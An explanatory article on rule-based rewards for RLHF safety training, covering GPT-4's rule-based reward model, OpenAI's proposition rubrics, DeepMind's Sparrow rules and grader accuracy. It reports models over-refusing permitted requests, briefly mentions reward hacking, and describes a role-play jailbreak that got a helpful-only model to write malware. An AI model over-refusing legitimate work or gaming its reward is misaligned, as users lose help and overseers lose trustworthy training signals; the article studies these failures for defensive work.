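# Rule-based reward models for penalising policy violations in reinforcement learning from human feedback

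## What a rule-based reward adds to learning from human preferences

A rule-based reward is a score based on whether a language model's answer follows explicit written rules. Developers use it late in a chatbot's training to supplement reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests. In RLHF, the main score comes from a preference reward model, a separate network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and gives each new answer a single number. The rule-based reward raises or lowers that number depending on whether the answer follows the rules. OpenAI used such a reward for GPT-4, released in 2023, and published a much fuller account of the technique in 2024.

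The developer sets the rules in two policies. A content policy sorts requests and outputs into categories and states which ones are disallowed, and a behaviour policy states how the model should respond to each category. A model can violate these policies by giving a recipe for a bomb, or by refusing to say where cigarettes are cheap if the policy permits the question. Refusing an allowed request is called over-refusal. It needs its own name because the easiest way to stop a model from giving disallowed content is to make it refuse more of everything.

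### How a model learns from comparisons

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, called demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

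Next came the comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. From these pairs the team trained the preference reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training minimises a pairwise logistic loss:

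$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. That value is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If $y_w$ scores 2 points above $y_l$, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss (before averaging). If $y_w$ scores 2 points below $y_l$, the pair adds 2.13, and training raises the score of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$.

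This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 points to every score would not change it, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This matters for safety because the reward model learns only which of two answers people liked better. When both answers break the rules, it still learns to score one above the other, because nothing in the loss marks an answer as unacceptable.

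In the last step the model writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Leaving out a term that protects performance on older benchmarks, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

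where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the same answer had at the start, after the demonstrations. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It makes the model pay for drifting away from its starting point. One reason to want this, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) spells out, is that a reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what it met in its own training. A model that drifts far enough will find strange answers that score well for no good reason.

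The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward an answer loses for becoming more likely than it was before training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of methods for learning from preferences, usually set $\beta$ to 0.05. Suppose training makes each of the 200 tokens (word fragments) in an answer 10% more likely. The logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one is then about 19, and the answer loses roughly 0.95 points of reward. The paper lowered $\beta$ to 0.0325 for its largest reward models, on the grounds that better reward models are harder to exploit.

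Learning from human preferences works very well for its intended purpose. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Nobody had to write down what makes an answer clear or useful, because the contractors recognised it and the reward model learned it from their rankings.

### How violations get through

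The first weakness of human preference data lies in the instructions contractors receive. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors ranking training answers to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because doing otherwise required design decisions that the team chose to postpone. They used a different standard for the final evaluation, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first because those were what they really cared about. The contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which is respectable for matters of taste but an unreliable basis for rules that the model must never break.

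OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes undesired behaviour after RLHF to instructions that left some cases open. The model could be too permissive or too cautious. An early version gave an overview of how to build a bomb, and an early version also declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, classing them with illegal or harmful products.

Annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's main paper on the subject, gives an example from one of its experiments. When ranking answers to users who had written about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to a user in another country. No one had asked for this preference, and a reward model cannot distinguish it from the preferences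 that the developers did want.

Even with careful instructions for annotators, preference data can cause problems if it contains the wrong mixture of examples. For their baseline, Mu and colleagues used annotators who had worked with similar safety prompts for months and had detailed guidance on scoring. The first model trained on this data had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. The team traced the refusals to the comparisons. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety data made up just 1% of all the comparisons. To correct this, the researchers replaced one imperfect answer per safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50,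 then trained again.

Even good preference data goes out of date. Companies revise their policies as models gain abilities and users find new uses for them, but models trained on older rankings still learn the old policy. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports this problem with OpenAI's own feedback data. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a preference reward model whose safety data was out of date, and it refused too many legitimate requests. When they added a rule-based reward to the same reward model, over-refusals fell by 10% and safety also improved.

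In all these cases, a rule takes effect only after several steps. A developer writes the rule into instructions, annotators interpret the instructions and produce rankings, and a network learns from the rankings to assign a single score. An error at any step stays hidden until someone trains a model and looks at how it behaves.

### Adding a second score

A rule-based reward shortens that route. While the model is training, a grader (usually another language model) receives each answer along with the written rules and judges whether the answer satisfies them. The training program turns the judgement into a number and adds it to the preference score:

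$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{preference}}(x,y) + R_{\text{rule}}(x,y)$$

The rule-based reward is added to the preference reward, and the rest of the training loop, including the KL penalty, stays the same. Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions, and the preference reward model gives 3 points to a thorough recipe and 1 point to a brief refusal. Reinforcement learning will then make the recipe more likely. If the rule reward subtracts 4 points for disallowed content and adds 1 for a proper refusal, the totals become −1 and 2, and training favours the refusal. If it subtracts only 1 point and adds nothing, the recipe still scores higher, 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but this problem is why Mu and colleagues fit the weights of their rules to the particular preference reward model in use.

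This arrangement uses each score for what it measures well. In OpenAI's example of an essay, a rule can forbid slang, while human feedback covers overall coherence, which no one knows how to reduce to a checklist. A change to a rule also applies to every later answer without a new round of rankings. Rules still take labour, as human data does. Mu and colleagues had to rewrite the grader's instructions repeatedly and check its results against answers they had labelled by hand, which is similar to the weekly audits a manager of annotators carries out. They claim only that a mistake in the rules takes far less time to fix.

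Other designs place the rule check at a different point in the process. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) used a rule model trained on human judgements of violations. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to safe-completions, where the reward penalises unsafe output instead of teaching the model which requests to refuse.

### The rule-based reward model in GPT-4

OpenAI called its version a rule-based reward model, or RBRM. The name suggests something specially built, but according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* the RBRM was GPT-4 itself, working as a classifier from written instructions alone, without example classifications. It took three inputs: the user's prompt (which was optional), the answer from the model in training, and a rubric that a human had written. The rubric worked like a multiple-choice question. In the simplified form that OpenAI gives, the grader had to place the answer in one of four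 classes:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The reward depended on the request as well as the class of the answer. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. The same polite refusal could therefore earn a reward on one prompt but not on another, so sorting the prompts mattered as much as grading the answers. If a harmful request had been sorted as safe, GPT-4 would have been rewarded for not refusing it. OpenAI sorted the prompts with its moderation software, GPT-4 and human reviewers.

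The rubrics in actual use were more detailed. One that OpenAI published has eighteen lettered options. The grader first checks whether the message is a refusal, gives reasons, or contains harmful content. The first option covers only a bare apology and a statement of inability, without the word "we", a reason, or any mention of safety, laws or guidelines. Few annotators would apply a distinction like that consistently across thousands of answers. Oddly, the grader is told to print its letter before reasoning step by step, so the reasoning cannot influence the letter.

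OpenAI paid particular attention to requests near the boundary of what it allowed. It had its models rewrite disallowed prompts as allowed ones that were as similar as possible to the originals, and it used RBRMs to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. It also added artificial examples of well-phrased refusals to the demonstrations, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally, so an RBRM cannot reinforce a style of refusal that the model never uses.

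The preference data sometimes conflicted with the RBRM. If annotators had ranked a detailed answer to a disallowed request above a refusal, the preference reward model would push GPT-4 towards the answer while the RBRM pushed it towards refusing. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting comparisons and computed weights for the RBRM that would overcome the unwanted preferences that remained. The GPT-4 technical report gives no formula for these weights, and OpenAI withheld further details of the training method for competitive and safety reasons.

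OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and that it handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with policy 29% more often. The 82% is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 disallowed requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9. It also does not measure over-refusal, since a model that refused every request would achieve a 100% reduction.

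Neither figure measures what the RBRM contributed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are different models, and OpenAI had changed much else besides the reward. It had filtered erotic text out of the data for the first stage of training, collected rankings from people who were trying to break the model's safeguards, added the artificial refusals and edited the comparisons. OpenAI credits the improvement to the combination of these changes and the RBRM. Isolating the RBRM's effect would require two training runs that differ only in whether they use the rule reward, and OpenAI reported no such pair for GPT-4. The GPT-4 case does show that the technique is practical at the scale of a commercial product, and OpenAI kept using rule-based rewards in later models, including GPT-4o mini.

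### Another meaning of "rule-based reward"

Since 2025 the phrase has more often referred to rewards computed by ordinary computer programs. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) connects the popularity of these rewards with DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason through problems at length. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described a "rule-based RM" that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against test cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for R1-Zero, the first version of the reasoning model, was the sum of two such checks with equal weight, one for the correctness of the answer and one for its format.

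DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with programs, which are hard to fool, instead of neural reward models. It had observed that neural reward models invite reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without getting better at the task. That argument does not carry over to safety rules. No program can decide whether a refusal is judgemental or whether a story contains usable instructions for a crime, so a language model has to judge, and a language model is a neural network with weaknesses of its own. An RBRM is therefore probably easier to manipulate than the rule-based rewards described in the R1 literature.

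The two meanings overlap a little. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, points out that program checks fail in corner cases, and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 uses language models to judge answers for that reason. But those language models still judge whether an answer is correct, whereas an RBRM judges conduct.

For safety, DeepSeek used a learned reward model instead of either kind of rule-based reward. It assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines, and trained the model to predict the label. The guidelines affect the model's scores only through these labels, so if DeepSeek changed what it counts as unsafe, it would have to revise the labels and retrain the model.

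## Writing a policy as rules that can be checked

A policy meant for people leaves a lot to common sense. "Don't help with crime", for example, doesn't settle whether a model may summarise a murder trial, or whether it should apologise when it refuses to write malware. OpenAI's solution was to break a policy down in stages into statements that are either true or false of a given answer. Mu and colleagues published an example policy that shows each stage. It covers only a few kinds of harm and isn't one that OpenAI uses, but it treats those harms in about as much detail as a real policy would.

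### From requests to response types

The example content policy covers four areas and, in each, separates requests the model should refuse from requests that only touch on the subject. The behaviour policy assigns every category one of three response types. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for users in distress, acknowledges how they feel and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods of self-harm. Compliance means answering as helpfully as possible.

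| Content area | Requests to answer | Requests to refuse | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Classifying, translating or summarising sexual text | Illegal sexual content, such as anything involving minors | Hard |
| Hate speech | Classifying hateful text, summarising historical events | Hateful content | Hard |
| Criminal advice | News reports, historical summaries | Instructions for wrongdoing, such as a malware program | Hard |
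| Self-harm | Statistics, recovery, fiction | Statements of intent, requests for methods or encouragement | Soft |

The second column is meant to prevent over-refusal. If a user asks for a story whose main character dies by suicide, the model should write it. If a user writes "I want to end it all", the model should give a soft refusal, even though the user hasn't asked for anything.

The policy still has gaps. For example, a request for an erotic story about two adults has no obvious category, because it is neither a request for illegal sexual content nor a request to classify or translate something. Mu and colleagues treat the design of good policies as outside the scope of their work and assume that the relevant people have already deliberated. That is a large assumption, since every later stage builds on the policy.

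### Propositions and classes

"Respond with a hard refusal" is still too vague for a grader, so the next stage uses propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Mu and colleagues used 21 of them, such as "contains a short apology", "refers to a policy, law or ethical code" and "uses language that is insulting". The response type determines which propositions count (15 for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for compliance) and whether a trait is good or bad. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but the same encouragement is a flaw in a hard refusal of a request for malware, where it is irrelevant.

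Rules then combine the propositions into five classes, which are the same for all response types:

- ideal: the desired behaviour and no unwanted traits
- minimum acceptable style: the desired behaviour with some stylistic flaws
- unacceptable: the wrong behaviour, but logical and free of disallowed content
- illogical: an answer that doesn't follow from the conversation
- disallowed: an answer with disallowed content anywhere in it

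Mu and colleagues tested their models with a request for malicious code to send disguised as a website, made at the end of a long role play designed to get round the model's safeguards. The request counts as seeking criminal advice, so the right response is a hard refusal. It must contain a short apology and a clear statement that the model can't comply, and nothing else. Mentioning a policy, claiming human feelings, asking for more information and recommending professional help are unwanted. Judging, threatening or insulting the user, or speaking in the third person, makes the answer unacceptable.

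| Answer to the request for malicious code | Deciding proposition | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." | Apology and refusal, nothing else | Ideal |
| "I'm sorry, but the law doesn't allow me to help with that." | Refers to a law | Minimum acceptable style |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help. That request is reprehensible." | Judges the user | Unacceptable |
| "Let's talk about pizza instead!" | Doesn't follow from the conversation | Illogical |
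| Malicious code | Contains disallowed content | Disallowed |

The first answer came from a model trained with the rule-based reward. The last came from a helpful-only model, which stayed in character and supplied the code. The three in between are illustrations of the paper's definitions. An apology followed by the code would still fall in the bottom class, because any disallowed content puts an answer there.

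Real judgemental refusals tend to be milder than the one in the table. When Mu and colleagues asked the helpful-only model how to make a bomb, it apologised, said it did not want to give out information about dangerous weapons, and offered to help with something that doesn't threaten people's lives. They marked this as a bad, judgemental refusal. It is as safe as the curt refusal, but the behaviour policy also covers tone.

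In training, the grader gives each proposition a probability instead of a yes or no. For each of the five classes, the program multiplies the probabilities of the attached propositions, then rescales the five products so that they add up to 1. If the products were 0.6 for ideal, 0.2 for minimum acceptable style and 0 for the rest, the answer would count as 75% ideal and 25% minimum acceptable style. The developers decide separately how much reward each class earns when they fit the weights.

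A harmless request can contain an alarming word, such as "What is the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game?" The model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels apologised and said it couldn't assist. Almost the same reply was ideal for the malware request, but here it is an over-refusal because the response type is compliance. In the simplified version of the ranking rules for compliance, a complete and accurate answer is ideal, a partial answer ranks lower, and an answer that doesn't comply at all is unacceptable. GPT-4's reward depended on the request in the same way, and some later designs reduce that dependence by judging the output itself.

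### Why narrow questions are easier to judge

Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on a single, specific task, such as spotting an apology, than on rating an answer against a long policy. They report no direct comparison of the two, but there is good reason to expect this difference.

The alternative is to have annotators score the whole response themselves. A simplified instruction in the same paper tells them to give a perfect hard refusal 7 points, take off a point for each undesirable quality, and give 1 point to a refusal with disallowed content. To arrive at a 4, an annotator has to notice every flaw, decide whether each one counts, and subtract. Two annotators can disagree at any of these steps, and the final score doesn't show which one. With propositions, the grader only has to judge whether each one is true of the response. Those judgments are then weighed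 by written rules in the same way every time, and a developer who disagrees with a result can see which proposition produced it.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a further problem with numerical scales. The range of the scale affects how closely language models agree with human raters, even when each group is almost perfectly consistent within itself. Agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5. This is a reason to distrust raw ratings, but it isn't direct evidence that yes-or-no questions work better.

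People also seem to agree more when they judge specific attributes than when they judge answers overall. In a check in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared pairs of answers, first overall and then on separate attributes. Agreement on the overall preference fell as low as 0.40 for some pairs, while agreement on attributes never fell below 0.58. The check used only 23 pairs, though, and 21 of them were chosen because language models disagreed about them.

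Some yes-or-no questions are broad. One of the 21 propositions is that an answer "contains disallowed content", and a grader must understand the content policy to judge it. Breaking a policy into propositions separates this difficult question from the easy ones about apologies and tone, but a grader still has to answer it.

### Sparrow's test

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) made the best direct comparison of specific rules with a general one while building DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, reported in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". The team couldn't derive the harm rules from observed failures, because the starting model rarely said anything harmful unless a user provoked it. So they took the risks from existing research, consulted a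 legal expert about legal, medical and financial advice, and then looked for conversations in which the model broke the rules. They kept each rule short enough for an annotator to understand without reading the others.

For the test, participants held 1,078 conversations with a chatbot built on DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. In 538 of them, participants tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against statements that "could be considered harmful", with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged all the conversations against all the rules, with two raters for each rule.

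Participants who tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule were more likely to succeed. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people think of as harmful even when they see it on a list. This matters for training because a classifier can't learn to detect a violation that hardly ever occurs in its data.

The raters also agreed more about specific rules. Glaese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. To make the comparison fair, they merged the judgements on specific rules into a single judgement of whether the chatbot had broken any of them. Alpha was 0.53 for the merged judgement (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46). An alpha of 0.53 still means a lot of disagreement for rules that are supposed to be easy to apply.

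The team also trained two classifiers on the 538 conversations that targeted specific rules. One took a rule and the conversation as input and estimated the probability that the rule was violated. Its score for the whole conversation was the highest probability across all the rules. The other learned only to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The team measured both by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen clean conversation. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

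| | Rule-conditioned classifier | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half the training data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier given the rules did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. This may be partly because the first classifier answered in words, using the language model's existing ability to follow instructions, while the second had a newly added output layer. The test also counted only violations of the specific rules as unsafe, so the general classifier got no credit for spotting anything else.

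At least 19 of the 566 conversations that probed the general rule (about 3%, though elsewhere the paper gives the total as 540) revealed harms that no specific rule covered. All of these harms involved misinformation or hazardous information. The participants could see the list of specific rules. Glaese and colleagues suggest using a general rule to find missing specific rules.

Both kinds of rule miss some harms because they are applied to one conversation at a time. A chatbot can follow a rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On Winogender, a test scored from 0 (no lean towards stereotypes) to 1 (always follows them), reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 0.06 to 0.10.

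### The case for general rules

A year after Sparrow, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very general principle as an alternative to specific rules in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model chooses the better of two answers according to a written principle, and those choices replace human rankings in training a preference reward model. The researchers built one such reward model with principles aimed at five specific traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation, and another with little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity.

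The general version discouraged the five traits nearly as well as the version designed for them. It also detected ordinary harmful content better than a reward model trained on human feedback did. Crowdworkers judged a chatbot trained against it to be almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles that addressed harmful content directly. Only the largest models generalised this well from so short an instruction. The result is attractive for developers worried about the harms missing from Sparrow's list, because a broad principle can cover cases that nobody foresaw.

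Kundu and colleagues found that detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms than a broad one did, and they acknowledged that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which discusses the experiment from a legal perspective, adds that the model's interpretation of "good for humanity" comes from its training data, so its developers can't easily predict how it will apply the principle. Current models probably interpret broad principles more sensibly than those of 2023 did, but that doesn't make their interpretations easier to check in advance. Asking what is good for humanity also doesn't settle whether a refusal should include an apology. Mu and colleagues similarly objected that Constitutional AI guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model too much discretion for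 a company that needs to enforce a detailed policy.

A more recent result supports general rules of a different sort. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about written rules before answering. They used five safety rules, on topics such as privacy and illegal activity, and five general rules to be informative, helpful, rigorous, thorough and balanced. When they left out the general rules, the models refused more harmless requests, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) barely changed.

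| Model | Rules | Over-refusal rate (%) | Jailbreak safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | All ten | 11.64 | 93.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Safety rules only | 15.87 | 92.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | All ten | 14.07 | 94.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Safety rules only | 18.67 | 94.11 |

Wu and colleagues used these rules to produce training examples, not to score responses as a rule-based reward does. They put the rules in the prompt, had the model write out its reasoning, discarded the examples that ended in the wrong kind of answer, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Unlike Sparrow's broad prohibitions, their general rules state a duty to help, and the experiment suggests that a list made up entirely of prohibitions produces an overcautious model. The compliance rules in Mu and colleagues' policy serve the same purpose.

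### Choosing rules from a long list

If specific rules work better but always leave gaps, it makes sense to write more of them, but most rules in a long list are irrelevant to any particular answer, and checking them all takes time and adds noise. Mu and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the response type determines which propositions apply. *C3AI* (2025) instead shortened the list, reducing 58 of Anthropic's principles to a fixed set of 15 for training.

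Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose the rules afresh for each pair of answers. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, a language model scores each answer between 0 and 1 on every rule. The method then picks the set $S$ of five rules that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S}\Big(\big|\psi_i(x,y_A)-\psi_i(x,y_B)\big| + \gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)\Big)$$

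where $\psi_i$ is the score on rule $u_i$, $\text{sim}$ measures how closely the rule's text matches the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets how much that match counts. The first term favours rules on which the answers differ. If both answers score 0.9 on privacy, the privacy rule can't help to choose between them, but a rule on violence that gives them 0.9 and 0.2 can. The second term keeps out irrelevant rules, such as one about sexual harassment when the user has asked how to put out a fire at work.

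To avoid scoring every answer on 100 rules, Li and colleagues did so only once, for 63,000 pairs, and trained a small model to predict from the prompt and the answers which five rules to use. A larger model then scores new pairs on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average score becomes the preferred one. These preference labels are used to train an ordinary reward model, so the rules affect the chatbot only indirectly.

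Fine-tuning an existing reward model on 1,000 pairs labelled this way raised its safety score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 92.7 to 95.1. Labels based on all 100 rules gave 93.9 and labels based on five random rules gave 93.3, so selecting the rules helped. Most of the improvement came from one set of 136 questions that a model should refuse to answer, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2%, or about 19 more questions judged correctly. On 250 safe requests that a model should answer, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%, or 8 more errors.

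The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences. Replacing the original human labels raised the overall safety score from 91.2 to 93.7 but lowered accuracy on safe requests from 94.0% to 89.6%. Accuracy probably fell because all 100 rules in the pool are about safety, so a needless refusal breaks few of them.

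## Building the grader that detects violations

Once developers have split a policy into separate questions, they need a grader that can answer those questions for thousands of new responses without human help. For Sparrow, DeepMind collected human judgements of rule violations and trained a classifier on them. OpenAI instead wrote instructions for an existing language model, and used human judgements only to check and improve the instructions.

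### Training a classifier on human judgements

Sparrow's rule model, like the chatbot itself, started as a copy of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Glaese and colleagues gave it each conversation in a fixed template that ended by asking whether Sparrow had followed a particular rule, with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers. For a conversation $x$, a rule $u$ and a human label $a$ (Yes or No), training minimises

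$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x, u)$$

where $p_\theta(a \mid x,u)$ is the probability that the rule model gives to the human's answer. If a person said No and the rule model gives No a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gives No only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. After training, the probability of No is an estimate of the chance that Sparrow broke the rule at some point in the conversation.

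The rule comes near the end of the template, after the conversation, so the computer can process the conversation once and reuse the work for all 23 rules. Adding a rule therefore takes little computation, though it still requires new human judgements.

Those judgements came mainly from conversations in which participants tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. Participants rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Glaese and colleagues discarded the "unsure" ratings and merged the rest into two labels, break and follow. They collected 14,576 of these conversations and set aside 30% for testing. As Sparrow improved, participants probed the newer versions, so the data stayed close to the violations the current model still committed.

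The amount of data varied a great deal between rules. The last column below multiplies the number of ratings by the violation rate.

| Rule | Ratings | Violation rate | Violations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feelings or emotions | 4,302 | 41% | 1,760 |
| Not human | 2,476 | 33% | 820 |
| No medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | 220 |
| No legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | 80 |
| No threats | 517 | 9% | 50 |
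| No sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | 40 |

The rule model's training data included many examples of a chatbot claiming to have feelings, but only a few dozen of sexual aggression. This was partly deliberate, because the team protected participants by limiting how much data it collected on distressing topics and letting them skip any rule. Building any grader of this kind involves the same difficulty, because someone has to provoke and read the worst answers.

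The finished Sparrow chatbot broke most rules less often than the version the team started with, but it did not improve on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that a shortage of data was one cause. It can't be the only one, because medical advice had more ratings than the 1,013 for financial advice, on which Sparrow did improve. They also point out that Sparrow often found web pages that supported bad advice, and that many of the people who supplied preference data had never worked with the rules, so they may have favoured answers that broke them.

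### Prompting a language model

Mu and colleagues didn't train their grader on violations at all. They wrote a separate prompt for each proposition, which describes the relevant parts of the policy, gives a few worked examples and tells the grader to reply only "yes" or "no". The program doesn't use the reply itself. It reads off the probabilities that the grader assigns to the two words and turns them into an estimate that the proposition is true. A simple way to do this is

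$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, $\phi$ is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Mu and colleagues call such a number a feature, and the rule-based reward is a weighted sum of features. Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer allows the reward to reflect differences of degree. As an apology, "I'm so sorry" might score 0.99 and "Regrettably, no" only 0.6.

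The grader was a helpful-only model, trained on examples of helpful conversations and given no safety training. Although such a model will write malware, in tests it had higher precision on disallowed content than a safety-trained model, meaning that a larger share of the answers it flagged did contain such content. This is probably because safety training makes a model treat any sensitive subject as a warning sign, whereas a grader has to distinguish a news report about a bombing from instructions for making a bomb. A safety-trained model might also refuse to discuss the text it is supposed to grade.

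The prompts needed a good deal of work. For each proposition, the procedure was as follows:

1. Generate answers with known traits. The team chose the traits it wanted, such as a refusal that judges the user, and prompted a helpful-only model to write one. Automatic filters checked the result, and the team tried again if the trait was missing.
2. Label the answers by hand. Researchers marked the propositions as true or false for 518 answers, of which 268 were replies to requests that the model should answer, 132 called for a hard refusal and 118 for a soft one.
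3. Run the current prompt on the labelled answers, measure its accuracy and read the mistakes.
4. Rewrite the prompt to prevent those mistakes, then repeat from step 3. This usually took a few rounds.

For example, if the grader counts "I can't help with that" as an apology, the developer adds a sentence to its prompt saying that a refusal without an expression of regret isn't an apology, then runs the new prompt on the labelled answers again.

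Sparrow needed 28 times as many conversations as Mu and colleagues, but only about three times as many human judgements. Its rule model used about 27,500 ratings. Mu and colleagues judged many propositions for each answer, making between 7,600 and 10,900 judgements in total, depending on whether they labelled only the relevant propositions or all 21. The bigger difference is that a helpful-only model wrote their bad answers on request, so nobody had to spend hours provoking a chatbot.

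### Accuracy and the size of the grader

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the others took a small fraction of the computing power to train. The table gives their average accuracy across all propositions, followed by the share of comparisons in which the combined reward (preference score plus rule reward) ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one.

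| Grader | Training compute relative to largest | Accuracy | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

These accuracies come from the same 518 answers that the team used to tune the prompts, so they probably overstate the grader's performance somewhat. The answers are also synthetic, and a model in training may develop flaws that nobody requested when generating them.

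The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss, most likely because it output yes for nearly everything. It was right only 2.9% of the time on whether an answer "uses language that is threatening", which is what a grader that always output yes would score if 2.9% of the answers were threatening. The same reasoning makes some of the high scores less impressive. The smallest grader scored 7.4% on disallowed content, which suggests that about 7.4% of the answers contained any. A grader that always output no would then be right about 92.6% of the time. The small and medium graders scored 92.5% and 92.9%, so they may have learned almost nothing about the proposition that matters most for safety. The large grader's 96.9% is an improvement, but it still made more than two errors for every five that a grader that always output no would make.

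The large grader did worst on these propositions:

- "fully complies" (82.9%)
- "prescribes solutions" (86.2%)
- "gently encourages the user to seek help" (87.9%)
- "provides additional content beyond a brief refusal" (88.8%)

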